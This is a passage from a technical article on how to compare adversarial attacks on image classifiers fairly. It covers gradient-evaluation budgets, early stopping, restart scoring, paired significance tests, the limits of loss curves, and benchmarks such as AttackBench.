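| Attack | Calculation | Gradient evaluations | Equivalent 100-step PGD runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 1 × 20 × 1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 × 100 × 1 | 100 | 1 |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten runs | 10 × 20 × 1 | 200 | 2 |
| APGD, nine target classes | 9 × 100 × 1 | 900 | 9 |
| Smoothing, 16 noisy copies | 1 × 100 × 16 | 1,600 | 16 |
| EOT, 20 samples | 1 × 100 × 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
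| EOT, 20 samples, longer run | 1 × 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Smoothing and EOT on a 16 × 16 grid | 1 × 10 × 256 | 2,560 | 25.6 |

If a smoothed attack uses 16 gradient evaluations per step, comparing 100 of its steps with 100 steps of PGD gives it 16 times the computation. A fairer test would allow PGD 1,600 evaluations too and try several ways of dividing them between steps and restarts. Against a randomised defence, plain PGD should also be tested with many short steps, which average out some of the noise. On a deterministic network, averaging with EOT doesn't change the gradient, because every sample is the same.

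Comparing PGD with an attack that uses only forward passes requires converting the attack's queries into gradient evaluations. If the backward pass takes about as long as the forward pass, Square Attack's 5,000 queries take about as long as 2,500 gradient evaluations.

Early stopping can make evaluation counts misleading. Suppose an attack runs for up to 100 steps on each of 10,000 images and breaks half of them after five steps on average. It uses 525,000 evaluations if it stops on each image as soon as it succeeds, and a million if it always runs all 100 steps. PGD without early stopping would then appear about half as fast, but adding early stopping to PGD would remove the difference.

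Restarts on surviving images have a similar effect on running time. In Yamamura and colleagues' timings, five runs of APGD took only 3.3 times as long as one, about what one would expect if each restart skips the images that earlier runs have broken. Running times are useful to people who want to use the attack, but they also depend on the hardware and the code. Reporting the number of evaluations per surviving image as well avoids this problem.

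### Other ways to get a false gain

A badly chosen step size can make PGD look weak. Chiang and colleagues found that tuning the step size made PGD stronger than the leaderboard version they had used as a baseline. The same effort should go into tuning both attacks, on images outside the final test set. Otherwise the attack with more settings to choose from has an advantage even if it is no better. If ten settings are equally good and chance moves each result by about 0.1 points, the best of the ten will look about 0.15 points stronger than a typical one.

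A new attack may also use a new loss. In Croce and Hein's tests, switching to the margin loss strengthened the attack far more than APGD's better step rule did. They could separate the two effects because they ran PGD, PGD with momentum and APGD with each of three losses. The effect of the loss depends on the network, though, and the margin loss made PGD slightly weaker on the two challenge networks.

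Restarts count as part of the attack, and there are two ways to score them. Suppose two runs each break 50 of 100 images, with 45 images in common. Keeping the best result for each image gives 55 broken images, while keeping the better run gives 50. If the new attack is scored per image and PGD by its better run, the new attack gains five percentage points from the difference in scoring alone.

A new attack can also look stronger than PGD if it stops at its first success while PGD is scored on its last point. If PGD ends up cycling between a point that fools the network and one that doesn't on 2% of images, and the last step is equally likely to land on either, PGD loses credit for half of those images. The new attack then appears to gain one percentage point.

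The choice of networks can distort an average. On the 42 CIFAR-10 networks that Yamamura and colleagues tested, ACG's success rate was on average 0.61 percentage points higher than APGD's. Without the one network where it was 6.1 points higher, the average gain falls to 0.48. A network with masked gradients can distort the average much more. For example, if an attack gains 0.2 points on nine networks and 20 on a tenth, its average gain is 2.2 points, which is not close to its gain on any of them. Reporting results for each network, or at least the median, avoids this problem. Networks with masked gradients still belong in a test, but in a separate group, since an attack may do well on them because it moves erratically.

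Small mismatches in attack settings can matter when the reported gain is small. Some CIFAR-10 papers use a radius of 0.031, which is about 1% smaller than the 8/255 used in others. Papers should also state which images a success rate covers. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, which classifies 87.14% of clean images correctly, AutoAttack's success rate is 56% over all test images but 49% over those the network originally classified correctly.

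### When is a lead larger than chance?

Two attacks tested on the same images usually agree on most of them. Only the images on which they disagree give any evidence about which is stronger. Let b be the number that only the new attack breaks and c the number that only PGD breaks. The new attack's lead is b − c images. If the two attacks are equally strong, each of the n = b + c disagreements is like a coin toss, and the lead has a standard deviation of √n. It reaches the usual 5% level of significance when

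(b − c) / √n ≥ 1.96

WITCHcraft's 0.09-point lead over PGD at 100 steps is nine images out of 10,000. By this formula, the lead is significant only if the attacks' results differ on about 21 images or fewer, for example if only WITCHcraft succeeds on 15 and only PGD succeeds on 6. The formula is approximate for such small numbers. In an exact calculation, two equally strong attacks would produce a split at least this uneven 7.8% of the time, and the limit falls to 17 images, split 13 to 4.

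Chiang and colleagues don't report how many images the attacks disagreed on, but the number is probably larger than 21, since even two runs of the same attack can disagree on more than that. If the hypothetical test set from the earlier restarts example were scaled up to 10,000 images, two runs from different random starts would disagree on about 156. The difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of 12.5 images, so one run would lead the other by nine or more about half the time. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, ten restarts of 20-step PGD broke 183 more images than a single run, which suggests that the starting point matters for well over 21 images, at least in short runs.

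WITCHcraft led PGD by 112 images at 20 steps. This lead would be statistically significant even if the two attacks had different outcomes on more than 3,000 images, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, a poorly tuned step size in the PGD baseline could still account for much of the lead.

Yamamura and colleagues report how often ACG and APGD disagree. Averaged over CIFAR-10 networks, ACG broke 68 images per 10,000 that APGD missed, and APGD broke 6 that ACG missed. If the two attacks were equally strong, the probability of a split at least this uneven on a single network would be about 2 in 100 trillion. These counts are averages, not results from one network, and the network with the 6.1-point gain raises the average, but the split on a typical network would still be very unlikely to arise by chance. The smallest gain on any of these networks was 14 images. If APGD also broke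 six images there that ACG missed, the split would be 20 to 6, with a probability of about 1%.

Treating the two accuracies as independent would hide this difference. With 10,000 images and accuracy around 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points for each accuracy and 0.7 points for the difference between two independent ones, so ACG's average lead of 0.62 points would look like noise. A real gain is also harder to detect on a smaller test set. With 1,000 images, ACG's split would be about 7 to 1, and two equally strong attacks would produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time.

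The paired test accounts for chance in the choice of test images, but not in each attack's random choices. Checking whether a lead would survive new random choices requires repeating both attacks with different seeds. In the hypothetical test set, an attack's count varies between runs with a standard deviation of about nine images, so confirming a true lead of nine would take about eight runs of each attack. Yamamura and colleagues used a single fixed seed, although the first run of ACG has no random choices and the gain recurred on 63 of 64 networks.

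Results against a randomised defence vary between runs even when the attack stays the same. Over five runs of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein found standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.20 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The standard deviations were 0.82 and 0.85 points for the two defences that they tested on only 1,000 images to limit computation.

### What loss curves leave out

Some papers compare attacks by how fast or how far they raise the average loss, but a higher average loss does not guarantee more errors. Suppose a ten-class network has a cross-entropy of 0.39 on every image after an attack. The true class then has a probability of 68% on each image, and the network makes no mistakes. If the loss is instead 0.1 on 90% of images and 3 on the rest, the average is the same, but the network gets 10% of the images wrong. In Croce and Hein's comparison on four networks, APGD reached a higher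 average loss than PGD with momentum for every budget, but it gave lower robust accuracy in almost every case, not all.

Durgule's August 2026 study examined several such measurements on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. One was trained ordinarily, and the other two were trained adversarially at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Durgule recorded a single 20-step PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network, and measured robust accuracy separately with three restarts.

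| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Under attacks at ε = 0.1, the average losses of the two adversarially trained networks ended at 0.388 and 0.440. These similar losses are unsurprising, because the networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points at that radius. Durgule instead contrasts the losses with the gap of nearly 60 points in robust accuracy at ε = 0.2, and concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is. The comparison shows only that a loss curve at one radius can't predict robustness at a larger one.

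The results on gradient alignment are stronger evidence. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the other. Their robust accuracies at this radius were nearly equal, with the second network slightly more robust. The consistency of the gradients during PGD is therefore not a sign of how robust a network is.

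Durgule found that the step at which PGD first fools the network separated the three networks best. This measurement partly includes robust accuracy, which counts the images that survive every step. The separation is also hard to reconcile with the table. At ε = 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified images survive on one adversarially trained network and about 89% on the other, so survivors should make up most of both distributions.

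Durgule considers 20 steps sufficient because the loss had levelled off by then, which is a common argument for short attacks. But Croce and Hein's longer runs showed that PGD's loss can level off below what APGD reaches, so another attack might still find a higher loss after this version of PGD has stopped improving.

### Checklists and AttackBench

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for testing defences, much of which also applies to comparing attacks. They ask evaluators to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, report the attack's settings, and verify that more iterations would not make the attack stronger. One of their sanity checks is to raise the radius until the attack succeeds on every image. They also recommend trying gradient-free and transfer attacks, and keeping the strongest result for each image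 rather than for the test set as a whole.

The results of using a checklist depend on the judgement of the person using it. Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow these guidelines could still overestimate robustness, which is one reason they fixed all of AutoAttack's settings in advance.

Pintor and colleagues instead proposed measurements that software can make during an attack. Their indicators of failure are useful for checking a PGD baseline before comparing anything with it:

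| Indicator | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The gradients are zero or undefined | Change the loss, or approximate the operation that blocks the gradient |
| The loss varies greatly between nearby points or repeated runs | Average the gradients |
| An earlier point succeeded but the last one didn't | Return the best point |
| The loss is still improving at the end | Use more steps or a different step size |
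| Perturbations from another model work better | Change the attack's loss or gradients |
| The attack fails even without a limit on δ | Repair the optimisation before trusting the result |

If the baseline shows any of these problems, a new attack may beat it merely by avoiding a fault that has a known remedy.

AttackBench, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests many attacks under the same rules. It limits the number of forward and backward passes so that an attack can't score higher by using more computation. It then compares each attack's results over a range of perturbation sizes with the best results that any tested attack achieved on the same network. An attack that always matches the best results gets the highest score, and scores are averaged over several networks. Because attacks are compared only with each other, an error that all of them miss doesn't affect the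 score.

Cinà and colleagues tested more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Only a few attacks consistently did better than the rest, although the paper introducing each new attack had typically shown it beating earlier ones. They also found bugs that weakened some attacks or stopped them from running. The same attack can therefore rank differently depending on which library it comes from, and a paper that compares its own code with a library's version of PGD is partly comparing the implementations as well as the attacks.
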